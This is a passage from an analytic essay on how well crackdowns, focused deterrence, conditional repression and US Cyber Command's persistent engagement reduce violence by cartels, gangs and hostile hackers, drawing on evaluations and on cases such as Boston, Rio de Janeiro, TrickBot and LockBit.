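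The paper also states that the cartels would have collapsed without at least 350 recruits a week, but this does not fit its other figures. Losses of 12,200 a year come to about 235 a week, and the cartels actually recruited roughly 350 to 370 a week.

The researchers then projected what different policies would achieve by 2027, compared with 2022.

| Policy | Change in weekly cartel deaths | Change in cartel membership |
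|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | +40% | +26% |
| Arrests double | +8% | +6% |
| Recruitment falls by half | −25% | −11% |

Cutting recruitment works better than increasing arrests mainly because the cartels recruit far more people than the state arrests. At 2021 rates, doubling arrests would remove another 5,700 people a year, but the cartels would still grow by 1,400. Halving recruitment would keep out 9,650 people, and the cartels would shrink by about 2,550. Recruits roughly equal deaths plus arrests plus growth, so halving recruitment has the larger immediate effect whenever deaths and growth together exceed arrests. In 2021 deaths and growth came to 13,600, more than twice the number of arrests, so halving recruitment would still have the larger effect if the counts were somewhat wrong.

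Deaths fall faster than membership because a smaller cartel has fewer killers and gives its rivals fewer targets. If every cartel shrank by 11 percent, deaths would fall by about 21 percent.

The mathematics is also unfavourable to arrests. For a single cartel with no rivals, the equation becomes

dC/dt = ρC − η − ωC²

If η is greater than ρ²/(4ω), the cartel shrinks at every size until it disappears. Since ρ is squared, a 10 percent rise in recruitment raises the number of arrests needed by 21 percent. Below that level of arrests, a large cartel survives, but a small enough one still loses members faster than it can replace them.

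In the growth model used earlier, police remove a fixed share of members, so a few survivors can rebuild the group. In this model, they make a fixed number of arrests, which can overwhelm a small group. This gives some support to breaking up cartels, if police then concentrate on the pieces. When there are many cartels, however, the model divides arrests among them in proportion to size, so splitting one in two does not change each member's risk of arrest, and the two halves may start killing each other.

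In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, Rojas (2023) objected that the 10 and 5 percent shares were guesses, and that the cartels' size cannot be worked out from their losses alone. If they recruit 1,000 people, they could have 100,000 members and a recruitment rate of 1 percent, or 50,000 members and a rate of 2 percent. The estimate of 175,000 members is therefore weak. Rojas also pointed out that a government could both cut recruitment and increase arrests, which would work better in the model than either policy alone.

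That objection refutes the words "the only way" in the title, but not the comparison between the two policies. A government would still need to know how to halve recruitment and what that would cost. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues recommend education and jobs for young men at risk of joining, but their model does not estimate how many recruits such programmes would prevent. The model also does not include leaders, so it cannot test the kingpin strategy directly.

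### The death of El Mencho

On 22 February 2026, Mexican special forces raided the town of Tapalpa in Jalisco and fatally wounded the head of the CJNG, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes ("El Mencho"). American intelligence supported the operation. García-Ponce reports that 25 members of Mexico's National Guard and seven cartel members died. Within hours the cartel was burning vehicles, blocking roads and fighting security forces in 20 states, and Guadalajara, Mexico's second-largest city, largely shut down. Good Authority reports that life returned to normal within days, even in Jalisco.

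García-Ponce had suggested that the CJNG might avoid a war over the succession because it worked as a network of regional franchises, whose bosses could keep their territories without fighting for control of the whole. *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"* (Corona, 2026) reported that Mexico's security secretary said in June that the cartel still had its regional leaders. In July, the US government named El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, as the new head, but *US Names El Mencho's Successor* (Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann, 2026) suggested that the cartel might have other plans.

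Figures on the aftermath are limited. The research group México Evalúa found that Jalisco had a lower rate of lethal violence than Mexico as a whole from January to May, according to El Occidental's *Jalisco se ubica por debajo de la media nacional en violencia letal* (2026). This makes it unlikely that a full-scale war broke out in the cartel's home state. But the raid came more than seven weeks into that period, and the rate may have risen while staying below the national average.

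The cartel remained active elsewhere. *Violence in Zacatecas, Mexico Surges as CJNG and Mayiza Clash* (Horrell, 2026) described a car bomb and rising violence in that northern state in September. This violence is hard to blame on El Mencho's death, since the CJNG and Sinaloa factions had been fighting there for years. In November, *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reported that the CJNG was still operating in the southern state of Guerrero and seeking alliances with local groups.

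So far the cartel has not broken into openly warring factions, as many researchers feared it would. It has not collapsed either, but the raid alone did not test Bonner's strategy, which also called for catching the likely successors and attacking the cartel's finances and supplies. The raid probably did not reduce the drug supply for long. Good Authority cites the political scientist Charles Brockett, who found that when large trafficking groups broke up in Colombia, Mexico and Guatemala, trafficking either held steady or dipped and then recovered.

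### Cartels as terrorist organisations

In February 2025 the United States designated six Mexican cartels, including Sinaloa and the CJNG, and two other Latin American gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. The designation makes it a crime to give these groups material support and allows the government to freeze their assets. It does not by itself authorise military force.

The Trump administration nonetheless began using force against people it accused of trafficking. On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. It later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific, and by the end of the year it had killed more than 100 people. The administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels. The UN human rights chief and many legal scholars replied that the crews were criminal suspects and that killing them was unlawful.

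Even without the legal objection, the strikes are a doubtful way to weaken a cartel. They killed boat crews, the kind of people Bonner considered easy to replace, not the lieutenants he thought mattered. They also targeted sea routes used mainly for cocaine, while most fentanyl enters the United States over land from Mexico. Fear may keep some crews ashore, as fear of drones restricted militants in Pakistan, but traffickers can raise the pay or use other routes.

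Labeling cartels as terrorists also encourages governments to expect that killing a cartel leader will work as it sometimes has against terrorists. Phillips argued in an earlier article on the political science site Good Authority that losing a leader can damage a terrorist group's momentum and public support. A cartel depends much less on either, and, as Price had pointed out, its profits keep attracting successors.

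American pressure may have had more effect on the Mexican government. The raid on El Mencho followed months in which President Trump accused President Claudia Sheinbaum of weakness and threatened to send troops. García-Ponce thought continued pressure might lead Mexico to pursue the cartel's regional commanders, finances and weapons suppliers as well. That would be closer to Bonner's original plan, but Mexico would still need police who could protect the towns those commanders now control. García-Ponce also favoured making enforcement depend on how criminal groups behave, which would give them a reason to be less violent.

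## Policing gangs and drug markets to reduce violence

Since the 1990s, police in some American cities have made enforcement depend on behaviour, though they have applied this to street gangs and drug corners rather than national cartels. They accept that drug selling will continue and concentrate on the people who shoot.

In a 2009 article on harm reduction in enforcement, the drug policy researchers Jonathan Caulkins and Peter Reuter argued that once a drug has a large, established market, more arrests do little to make it scarcer, because someone else will take over an arrested dealer's customers. But dealers differ greatly in how much harm they do for each gram they sell. A dealer who holds a street corner with a gun typically does more harm than one who delivers to regular customers at home. If the police concentrate on the most harmful ways of selling, dealers have a reason to give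 those up, even if they keep selling as much as before.

Suppose a market has 100 dealers, 20 of them armed, and the police arrest 20 dealers a year. If they pick them at random, every dealer runs a 20 percent risk, armed or not. If the police instead arrest 12 armed dealers and eight unarmed ones, the risk is 60 percent with a gun and 10 percent without. For a dealer who considers an arrest as bad as losing $40,000, carrying a gun now adds an expected cost of $20,000 a year. Newcomers who replace the arrested dealers face the same choice. If the number of armed dealers falls to five, the police can keep both risks unchanged with only 12 or 13 arrests a year.

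In the growth model, pressure works by removing members, so it has to continue at full strength. A threat takes much less police time when dealers obey it. But they have to know about it and believe it, and ordinary policing does little to ensure either.

### Boston's Operation Ceasefire

Focused deterrence means threatening specific groups with concentrated enforcement if they commit specified acts, usually shootings, and offering help if they stop. It began in Boston, where homicides of people aged 24 and under rose from 22 in 1987 to 73 in 1990, then averaged 44 a year from 1991 to 1995. In 1995 police, prosecutors, probation officers, outreach workers and Harvard researchers formed a working group to find a response.

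The group started by working out which gangs were fighting each other. It listed 61 gangs with about 1,300 members and concluded that feuds among them drove much of the killing. Officials already knew most of the members. Many were on probation, had outstanding warrants or sold drugs in the open, so the authorities had many ways to put pressure on them.

At a courthouse meeting on 15 May 1996, officials from each agency then warned about a dozen members of a gang called the Vamp Hill Kings that violence would now bring a joint response from all the agencies. Other crimes would still receive routine enforcement. The organisers called this "a promise, not a deal", because a gang that stopped shooting did not gain permission to sell drugs. A poster at the meeting showed Freddie Cardoza, a gang member with a long record who was serving 19 years and seven months in federal prison after police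 caught him with a single bullet.

If a gang kept shooting, the agencies punished the whole gang for whatever offenses they could prove. They flooded its drug corner with officers, served old warrants, tightened probation conditions and, in the worst cases, brought federal charges. They also told members why they were being punished and what would make it stop. The Intervale Posse ignored the warnings, and in August 1996 agents arrested 15 of its members on federal drug charges and eight on state charges. Officials then described the arrests at meetings with other gangs.

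Outreach workers offered gang members jobs, help returning to school and protection from their enemies. They also repeated the warning on the street, and some gang members trusted them more than the police.

The working group thought it could run only three or four full crackdowns at once, fewer than the number of active feuds. It planned to start with one pair of warring gangs, then warn their rivals not to take advantage, and move gradually across the city. This proved unnecessary, because most gangs became quieter after the first few operations. If a dozen gangs had tested the threat in the same month, the agencies could not have carried it out against all of them.

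### How much of the fall Ceasefire caused

The number of young homicide victims fell to 26 in 1996 and 15 in 1997. The Harvard researchers and a colleague associated the programme with a 63 percent fall in monthly youth homicides, after adjusting for trends, seasons, employment and the size of the youth population. Youth homicides also fell more, and more suddenly, in Boston than in most other large American cities.

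Ceasefire's effect is hard to measure because the programme covered every gang in Boston, leaving none for comparison, and youth homicide was falling across the country. In 2005, Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues compared Boston with the 95 largest American cities. Boston's youth gun homicides had fallen more steeply than average, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The programme also included a campaign against gun traffickers, so even a large effect would not show that the warnings alone had worked.

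Later evidence gives some support to the programme. Boston let Ceasefire lapse around 2000, and the city's homicides rose from 31 in 1999 to 75 in 2005. After officials revived it, Anthony Braga, one of the original researchers, and two colleagues compared gangs that received the warnings with similar gangs that did not. Shootings involving the warned gangs fell by about 31 percent relative to the others. This is roughly half the original estimate, which was for homicides, but it comes from a better comparison.

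### High Point's drug markets

Police in High Point, North Carolina, a city of about 100,000 people, adapted the method to street drug markets in 2004. As Reuter and Pollack (2012) explain in *Good Markets Make Bad Neighbors*, officers tried to identify every dealer in a market and film enough sales to convict each one. They arrested the violent dealers at once. They showed the others the evidence and promised not to jail them if they stopped selling immediately. Relatives and neighbours also urged them to stop, and social workers offered help.

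The police wanted to close a few disruptive marketplaces, and most buyers presumably found drugs somewhere else. An early before-and-after comparison found that violent crime fell 39 percent in the first target area, the West End. A more careful study compared the target areas with the rest of the city and estimated a drop of about 14 percent, with no sign that crime had moved to neighboring areas. Reuter and Pollack considered this a worthwhile result, because much of the remaining violence was domestic or had little to do with drugs.

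They doubted that the method would work as well in large cities. The West End market had 16 dealers, while a Chicago gang that other researchers studied in the 1990s had about 3,000 foot soldiers. Police can film 16 dealers in one investigation, but might not be able to film hundreds at once.

Places that copied High Point had varied results. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a research summary from a policing centre at George Mason University, reports no evidence of an effect in Montgomery County, Maryland. In Roanoke, Virginia, where officials followed the original plan closely, the summary reports that total crime fell 23 percent in one neighbourhood, but violent and drug crime did not change significantly. In a second neighbourhood, only violent crime fell significantly.

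### The evidence from other cities

*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) combined 50 evaluations and found that crime fell by 23 percent relative to comparison groups. Programmes aimed at gang violence had the largest effects. The nine evaluations that were randomised trials showed a smaller average reduction of 16 percent.

The other 41 studies compared places or people that officials had not assigned at random. Cities tend to adopt such programmes after an unusually violent period, and violence often falls after a peak whatever the police do. If a study's comparison group is poor, researchers can mistake that fall for an effect of the programme.

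The trials avoid this problem, but most of them did not test the Boston method. Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues point out in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* (2026) that the trials generally involved warnings to individuals, such as parolees or teenagers leaving detention. Preventing one gang shooting may also prevent the retaliation, and a trial that warns scattered individuals would miss most of that benefit. The only trial to randomise whole groups took place in the English West Midlands. Members of organised crime groups that received the programme were 35 percent less likely to be arrested than members of other groups, but gun violence there is very different from gun violence in an American city. The best available evidence on the gang version therefore still comes from non-randomised studies.

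One of the stronger evaluations comes from Baltimore. In January 2022 the city introduced the method in its Western police district, where analysts had counted 18 criminal groups with 615 to 735 members, about 2 percent of the district's population. Kapustin and colleagues compared the district's police beats with similar beats elsewhere in the city. They estimate that about a third fewer people were shot or killed over the first 18 months, and that carjackings fell by about 40 percent. They found no sign that the violence had moved to other areas.

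Total arrests did not change noticeably, but arrests for serious violent crimes rose by 81 percent. The police had redirected enforcement without increasing it, as Caulkins and Reuter recommended. The researchers could not separate the effects of fear, imprisonment and social services. Several of them, including Braga, had helped the city design or run the programme, although the two lead authors had no such ties.

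Baltimore's homicide rate fell by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2025, but that drop doesn't measure the effect of focused deterrence, because homicide fell in many American cities over those years. Baltimore's rate was about 25 percent lower than the researchers would have expected from other large cities. The Western district's improvement accounts for only about a fifth of that gap, and the programme's expansion to other districts may explain more of it.

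### Why the gains often fade

Baltimore had tried focused deterrence twice before. The first attempt began in 1998 and initially reduced violence, but broke down amid political infighting and obstruction by some of the agencies involved. The second began in the Western district in 2014 and was hampered by changes of management and weak social services. It ended amid the unrest in 2015 after Freddie Gray died from injuries he suffered in police custody.

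Such programmes need several agencies to keep working together on the same few groups, and often depend on a handful of people who can be promoted or voted out. They also become easier to neglect when they succeed, because regular meetings about gang shootings seem less urgent when there are fewer shootings. Braga and colleagues report persistent problems in carrying out the method properly and keeping it going. Their earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2019), found these problems most common in drug market programmes.

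If gang members shoot someone and see no special response, they learn that the warning was empty, even if officials never formally withdrew it. Officials may then have to carry out several expensive crackdowns before people believe them again.

### Conditional repression and Rio de Janeiro

Benjamin Lessing, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has applied a similar idea to drug cartels that fight the state. He distinguishes unconditional crackdowns, which target every trafficker as hard as possible, from conditional repression, which is harsher on those who use violence.

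Call the repression that a violent cartel faces s, and let a cartel that avoids violence face s(1 − c), where c measures how conditional the policy is. Violence then brings extra repression of

s − s(1 − c) = sc

If police crack down equally on violent and nonviolent traffickers, there is no extra penalty for violence, however harsh the crackdown is. A harsher crackdown can even increase violence. In *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, Lessing argues that it lets corrupt police demand bigger bribes, because traffickers have more to fear from being caught. Traffickers may respond by threatening or killing police to lower the bribes.

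He uses this to explain why crackdowns in Mexico brought a nine-fold increase in violence between cartels and the state, while in Brazil such violence fell by two-thirds. Mexico's president had promised to pursue every cartel without distinction. The Brazilian case is Rio de Janeiro's "pacification" programme, which began in late 2008 in the city's favelas, poor neighbourhoods that the state had long left to armed drug gangs.

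Officials in Rio announced which favela they would occupy, so traffickers could flee or put away their guns. Security forces then moved in and set up a permanent police post. Officers gave drug dealing a low priority and concentrated on keeping armed men off the streets. Police in the state killed 1,330 people in 2007 and 416 in 2013.

The gains did not last. InSight Crime, a news site that covers organised crime in Latin America, reports that early success created demand for more police posts, and that the expansion strained the programme's resources. The programme had 38 posts by 2014. Officers increasingly used excessive force, and in 2013 some of them tortured and killed Amarildo de Souza, a bricklayer from the favela of Rocinha. A state budget crisis followed. Traffickers returned openly to many favelas, and police killings in the state passed 1,800 in 2019. In October 2025, a single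 police raid on Alemão and Penha, two areas the programme had once covered, killed about 120 people.

This history supports Lessing's theory better than it supports the programme. Violence fell when police held back from traffickers who hid their guns, and rose again as that restraint disappeared. But the occupation also put thousands of officers in the favelas, so their presence may have reduced violence as much as the incentives did. Lessing's figures cover violence between traffickers and the state, whereas most of Mexico's drug killings are between traffickers. A government that wanted to prevent those killings would have to respond to them with extra repression too.

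### What the threat needs from its target

The authorities have to know which group committed an act of violence. In Boston and Baltimore, police and outreach workers could usually tell, because the gangs were small and local. In a Mexican town where several groups share gunmen or use each other's names, officials might punish the wrong group. A group that is punished for its rivals' killings has less reason to refrain from killing.

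For a threat to work, the target must also hear it and have something to lose. Gang members in Baltimore told interviewers that, after officials contacted them, they felt much more likely to be caught, and some changed their routines and friends. The threat would mean less to someone who expects to die soon or who welcomes death for a cause. It may also fail with a young man who believes a rival will kill him if he puts down his gun, so offers of protection or a new home can matter as much as the threat.

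Finally, someone in the group must be able to restrain the rest. In 1997 members of several Boston gangs complained to officials that a new group, the Buckshot Crew, was "going to ruin it for everybody". Collective punishment gave them a reason to care, but it also punished some people for shootings they could not have prevented. The kingpin strategy undermines this restraint by removing the leaders who might enforce an order to stop shooting.

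### Whether tolerance makes criminals stronger

Traffickers who avoid violence make more money under conditional repression than under an equally harsh campaign against everyone. Lessing told InSight Crime that political distaste for such bargains is often a bigger obstacle than organising them, citing El Salvador's gang truce as an example. This distaste is partly justified, because criminals can use a quiet period to buy weapons, bribe officials and tighten their hold on residents.

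São Paulo shows the danger that a gang will grow stronger while violence falls. The state's homicide rate fell by more than two-thirds after 1999, while a prison gang called the First Capital Command (PCC) came to settle disputes and restrict killings in many poor districts. Researchers disagree about how much the gang contributed to the fall. Over the same period, the PCC became one of South America's largest cocaine traffickers. Israel had a similar experience with Hamas, which grew stronger during periods of relative calm before 2023.

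In principle a government can make repression depend on more than violence. Lessing says it can deter whatever it likes, provided there is "a bright line" that everyone understands. It could reserve its harshest treatment for groups that kill, buy heavy weapons or corrupt judges. But each new condition makes the line less clear, and c falls back to zero if a group expects the full crackdown whether or not it shoots people.

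Tolerance is therefore safest with groups too small to turn their profits into political power. High Point's 16 dealers could not have corrupted the city's courts, however long the police left them alone. Mexico's old understandings with traffickers kept violence low for decades but relied on bribes. When those understandings broke down, the government had to fight the cartels with police and prosecutors who were used to taking cartel money.

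## Persistent engagement by US Cyber Command

US Cyber Command, the military organisation that defends American military networks and attacks foreign ones, has since 2018 contested hostile hackers' activity every day, whether or not they have just done something unusual. It calls this practice persistent engagement. The related Pentagon policy, "defend forward", is to stop hostile activity as close as possible to its source, usually on networks abroad. Persistent engagement is nearly the opposite of the approach in Boston, where officials told gangs exactly which acts would bring a crackdown.

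Cyber Command's main adversaries are the military and intelligence services of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with criminal gangs. The United States cannot eliminate another country's hackers and does not expect foreign governments to stop spying, so persistent engagement is in practice a doctrine for managing threats.

### The change of 2018

Until 2018 the United States mostly guarded its own networks and relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent serious attacks. Under a 2012 presidential directive, several agencies usually had to agree to an offensive operation, and the president had to approve any with significant consequences.

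In those years, no foreign government carried out a cyberattack on the United States comparable to an armed attack. But North Korea wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, Chinese hackers stole government records on more than 21 million people, and Russia interfered in the 2016 election. None of these was serious enough to justify a war, so the threat of war did little to deter them.

In 2018 the command published a new vision document based on persistent engagement. President Trump signed a memorandum that let the defense secretary approve many operations, and Congress classed secret cyber operations as a traditional military activity. The Pentagon adopted "defend forward" that September. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then the command's acting head, later told senators that the memorandum had increased the command's ability to carry out operations tenfold, according to the Senate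 Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

### The argument for constant contest

The theory comes mainly from Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, Cyber Command strategist Emily Goldman and political scientist Richard Harknett. It starts from the fact that computer networks have no equivalent of a defended border. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) argued in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* that rivals on connected networks are in "constant contact". New software keeps introducing weaknesses, so no defence stays effective for long. Looking for weaknesses takes few resources, and an intruder who finds one may be able to use it for months.

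Under these conditions, a government that waits for an attack serious enough to punish gives its rivals time to make many smaller gains, which can add up to a strategic loss. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, gave the example of North Korea, which has used stolen digital money to fund its nuclear and missile programmes. They presented persistent engagement as an alternative to deterrence for everything below the level of an armed attack. The aim is to make each hostile operation harder while it is happening, without relying on fear to prevent it.

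Fischerkeller and Harknett also expected repeated action to teach rivals where the limits are, which they called tacit bargaining in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining* (2018). A rival tries one kind of operation and the United States disrupts it. The rival tries another and meets less resistance. After many rounds, each side has a rough idea of what the other will tolerate, although they have never negotiated.

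This can work only if the American response varies with what the rival does, as Lessing argued about crackdowns on drug traffickers. If Cyber Command disrupts every operation it can reach, a Russian officer has no reason to prefer spying on an embassy to tampering with a power station. For the theory to work, Cyber Command must leave some hostile activity alone, or at least respond much more forcefully to the worst of it.

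Rivals can use persistent engagement too. In a Lawfare exchange with Fischerkeller, the cyber policy scholar Herb Lin asked why other countries could not use it to promote the rules they prefer. China, for instance, could keep breaking into American water and power systems until Washington treated this as normal.

### What the command does

Some of the command's teams break into foreign networks to disrupt hostile operations. They may cut off a server, corrupt data or disable the software that controls infected computers. The command rarely confirms these operations.

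Other teams work on partners' networks by invitation. In these "hunt forward" missions, specialists search for intruders, help the host remove them and bring home what they learn about the intruders' methods. Rudd (2026) reported in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* that the command had deployed such teams more than a hundred times to over 30 countries in recent years, including more than two dozen missions in 2025. One team went to Montenegro before the 2020 American election, partly to learn about tools that Russia might use against the United States.

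The command also publishes samples of malicious software it finds. Security companies can then update their products to detect it, so the hackers may have to rewrite a tool they were using against many targets at once. Publishing samples takes little effort and carries less risk of escalation than breaking into a foreign network. However, it also reveals that the United States has found the tool, and the hackers may respond by changing methods that American intelligence had been secretly monitoring.

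### Russia's Internet Research Agency, 2018

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American social media accounts during the 2016 election. Before the congressional elections of November 2018, Cyber Command sent messages to people involved in Russian influence operations to show that it knew who they were. On election day Cyber Command cut the company's internet connection and, according to the Washington Post, kept it offline for about a day while officials counted the votes.

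The Post also reported that the messages had alarmed managers enough for them to start looking for informers among their staff. Drones caused similar suspicion among militants in Pakistan. A Russian news site linked to the company gave a different account, saying the attack had destroyed two hard drives in an office server and wiped rented servers in Sweden and Estonia, but had failed to stop the company's work.

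Neither account gives the number of posts the operation prevented. An outage on election day was too late to affect posts from the previous weeks, though it may have prevented false claims of fraud as the results came in. Facebook had blocked about 115 suspicious accounts the day before, after a tip from American law enforcement, so a drop in Russian posts would have had two possible causes.

The effect on voters is even harder to measure. In a 2023 study, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the company's 2016 Twitter activity, which nobody was disrupting at the time. One percent of the users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposure to its posts, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. If the posts had so little effect in 2016, a day without them in 2018 probably changed few votes.

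The outage did not end the threat either. By 2020, people linked to the company were running accounts from Ghana and Nigeria and had hired unwitting American freelancers to write for a fake news site.

### The TrickBot botnet, 2020

TrickBot was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its Russian-speaking operators had infected more than a million machines since 2016. They stole bank passwords and sold access to gangs that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials feared that a ransomware attack could disable voter registration systems just before the 2020 presidential election.

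On 22 September 2020, computers infected with TrickBot received a false update that replaced the address of its control server with the computer's own address, so machines that accepted the update could no longer receive the criminals' orders. Someone sent another false update on 1 October and also filled the operators' database with millions of fake victims. The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command was responsible, and that officials wanted to keep the network's operators busy for a while but did not expect to dismantle it permanently.

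Microsoft and several partners then attacked the same botnet under an American court order, apparently without coordinating with the command. They identified 69 control servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and the companies disabled all but one. By 18 October they had taken down 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent.

That figure is an output measure, because it counts servers rather than victims. In the last week of October, ransomware called Ryuk, which TrickBot had often delivered, hit several American hospitals. The gang had started using another program, BazarLoader, to get into victims' networks. TrickBot also recovered. In February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked it the most common malware in the world, partly because police had just shut down its main rival, Emotet. TrickBot's operators abandoned it only in early 2022, by which time many were working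 with Conti, a larger ransomware gang.

The operation may still have achieved its immediate purpose. No ransomware attack seriously disrupted the election, although nobody knows whether the gang would have tried one. TrickBot's quick recovery shows how much faster a criminal network can regrow than an armed group. The illustrative group in the growth model took about five years to recover, and a botnet that grew at the same rate per week instead of per year would take about five weeks. A single disruption can therefore protect an event with a fixed date, such as an election, but lasting protection requires the defender to disrupt the botnet again every few weeks.

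### The police operation against LockBit

Police tried a different method against LockBit, the most active ransomware group of 2023. LockBit's leaders supplied software and a website to "affiliates", who carried out the attacks and kept most of the ransom. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries took over the group's systems. They seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people.

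The police also set out to ruin LockBit's reputation. Affiliates who logged in found a police message addressing them by username. The police used LockBit's own website to reveal that the group had kept data it had promised to delete after victims paid. In May they named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

LockBit had a new website running within five days, but its business did not recover as quickly. The National Crime Agency reported in May that the group's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent and that its active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69. The agency was judging its own operation, but an independent estimate by Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, also showed a decline, with payments to LockBit falling by about 79 percent in the second half of 2024. The group still survived, and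 it released a new version of its software in September 2025.

Its rivals took much of the business. RansomHub, which appeared the same month as the police operation, attracted affiliates by letting them collect ransoms themselves and pass on only 10 percent. It became one of the most active groups but disappeared in April 2025, and many of its affiliates moved to another gang, Qilin.

Even so, ransomware gangs as a whole earned less. Chainalysis estimated that victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023, $890 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025, though the 2025 figure will probably rise as the company identifies more payments. The fall since 2023 is large, even though the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by about half in 2025.

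The police operation can explain only part of this fall. Total payments were slightly higher in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, and fell only in the second half. By then the leaders of another large gang, BlackCat, had vanished with a $22 million ransom, cheating the affiliate who had earned it and giving criminals more reason to distrust each other. More victims were also refusing to pay, partly because they had better backups.

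The best explanation for LockBit's decline is that police damaged its relationship with its affiliates. TrickBot's operators could replace a server in days, but LockBit could not as easily convince criminals it was safe to work with. Cyber Command could use this method against other gangs. It would probably work less well against a Russian or Chinese intelligence service, which pays its staff and can protect them from arrest.

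### The case that persistent engagement has failed

In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Jason Healey, who helped set up the first American cyber command in 1998, and Jack Snyder, a scholar of international relations, argued that if the strategy were working, attacks by foreign states should by now be fewer or less severe. Eight years into the strategy, they saw no obvious fall in attacks and thought the consequences were getting worse. They noted that Cyber Command had promised a more stable cyberspace, but its reports to Congress listed dozens of activities and no case in which an adversary had backed down.

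Healey and Snyder gave no count of attacks, but American officials have said similar things. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, told Congress in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026) that China's state hackers were "undeterred" and that two of their groups had persisted even after the United States discovered them. She also cited an estimate that North Korean hackers had stolen more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about a third of everything they had ever taken. The 2018 vision predicted that persistent engagement would make many adversaries shift resources to defence and reduce their attacks, but there is little public sign of this so far.

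Healey and Snyder also objected that supporters had never said what would count as failure. Under the theory, a fall in attacks shows that the policy is working, while the absence of one is a reason to do more of the same. Healey had asked in 2018 how long success should take and how anyone would recognise it, but the command has not publicly answered.

The two also doubted that constant contest would lead to stable limits. In a stable system, a disturbance produces a reaction that brings the system back towards balance, as a thermostat does. In an unstable one, each reaction makes the next one larger. The response curves from Israel and Gaza can show the difference. Here b is the share of the perceived harm that each side returns, on top of a fixed one unit:

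reply = 1 + b × perceived harm

If b is 0.8 and both sides judge the harm correctly, the exchange settles at 1/(1 − 0.8), or five units. If each side overestimates the harm by half, the effective share rises to 1.2. An attack of ten units then brings successive replies of 13, 16.6 and about 21 units, and they keep growing.

Healey and Snyder think rivals are likely to misjudge each other in this way, because each considers its own operations acceptable and the other side's treacherous. Rivals may even disagree about what counts as an attack. American intelligence agencies concluded that Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he thought the United States was behind the Olympic doping scandal and the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records.

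The risk of escalation depends heavily on what the rivals want. In what Healey and Snyder call balanced competition, neither side seeks overall control, so each can decide on its own that escalation is not worthwhile. In a contest for dominance, each side hopes to win eventually and impose its own rules. Both then have much more to lose, and so have reason to take risks before giving in. Healey and Snyder think earlier American commanders leaned towards balanced competition and current leaders lean towards dominance. Sutton listed "Organize to Dominate" among the Pentagon's three cyber priorities in 2026. However, the change may be smaller than they suggest, since the subtitle of the command's 2018 vision was already "Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority".

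They recommended stronger defences and more research into other ways of reaching stability. Their best example of success is the sharp fall in Chinese theft of business secrets after the Obama administration began putting sustained political pressure on Beijing in 2013. The security company FireEye confirmed the fall but found that it had begun in 2014, more than a year before the two presidents reached an agreement on such theft. China was also reorganising its military hackers at the time. By late 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking the agreement, so political pressure may not have had a lasting effect either.

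### What defenders can answer

Supporters of persistent engagement can point out that years of constant contest have not led to war. In their 2023 letter, Fischerkeller and colleagues wrote that cyber operations had not caused escalation in everyday competition between nuclear-armed states, but warned that this might not hold in a crisis. Their evidence goes against the strongest fears of escalation. However, Healey and Snyder observe that the great powers have avoided attacking each other directly by any means, so the evidence does not prove that tacit limits exist.

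Supporters also argue that much of the benefit comes from what American teams learn on a partner's network, which can help companies and agencies at home close the same weakness. Fischerkeller and colleagues cite Cyclops Blink, a Russian botnet that the FBI dismantled in March 2022 before Russia had used it against American interests. Such an operation prevents an attack from one botnet but does not reduce the number of attempts Russia makes elsewhere.

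In 2025 Hartman told the Senate committee that China and others would always carry on some activity, and that the command had to concentrate on operations that could do serious damage to national security. On this view, the command should be judged by whether foreign hackers do less serious damage rather than by the total number of attacks. It could try to show such a reduction without claiming that it had stopped ordinary spying.

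The hardest reply to refute is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. Suppose serious intrusions rose from 100 to 200 a year after 2018, but would otherwise have reached 300. The command would then have prevented 100 intrusions in the latest year, even though the public count doubled. If intrusions would have reached 200 anyway, the command prevented none, and the public count would be the same. Better detection could also raise the count without any real increase in intrusions.

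This reply weakens the claim that persistent engagement has failed, but it is not evidence that the strategy has worked. The command could provide some evidence by recording, before each operation, how long it expects the disruption to last, then showing the results to congressional auditors in secret. It could also compare the hacking groups it disrupted with similar groups it left alone.

Some critics want the command to go further. At the same 2025 hearing, Senator Angus King complained that adversaries never faced consequences for attacking the United States and told Hartman, "you can't patch your way out of this". King wanted a declared policy of retaliation, possibly outside cyberspace. Hartman offered to discuss the matter in a closed session. He called deterrence essential to the command's strategy, although those who developed the theory insist that persistent engagement is something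 else. Outsiders will struggle to agree on a test of success if the people running the policy describe its purpose differently from the people who designed it.

### The American posture in 2026

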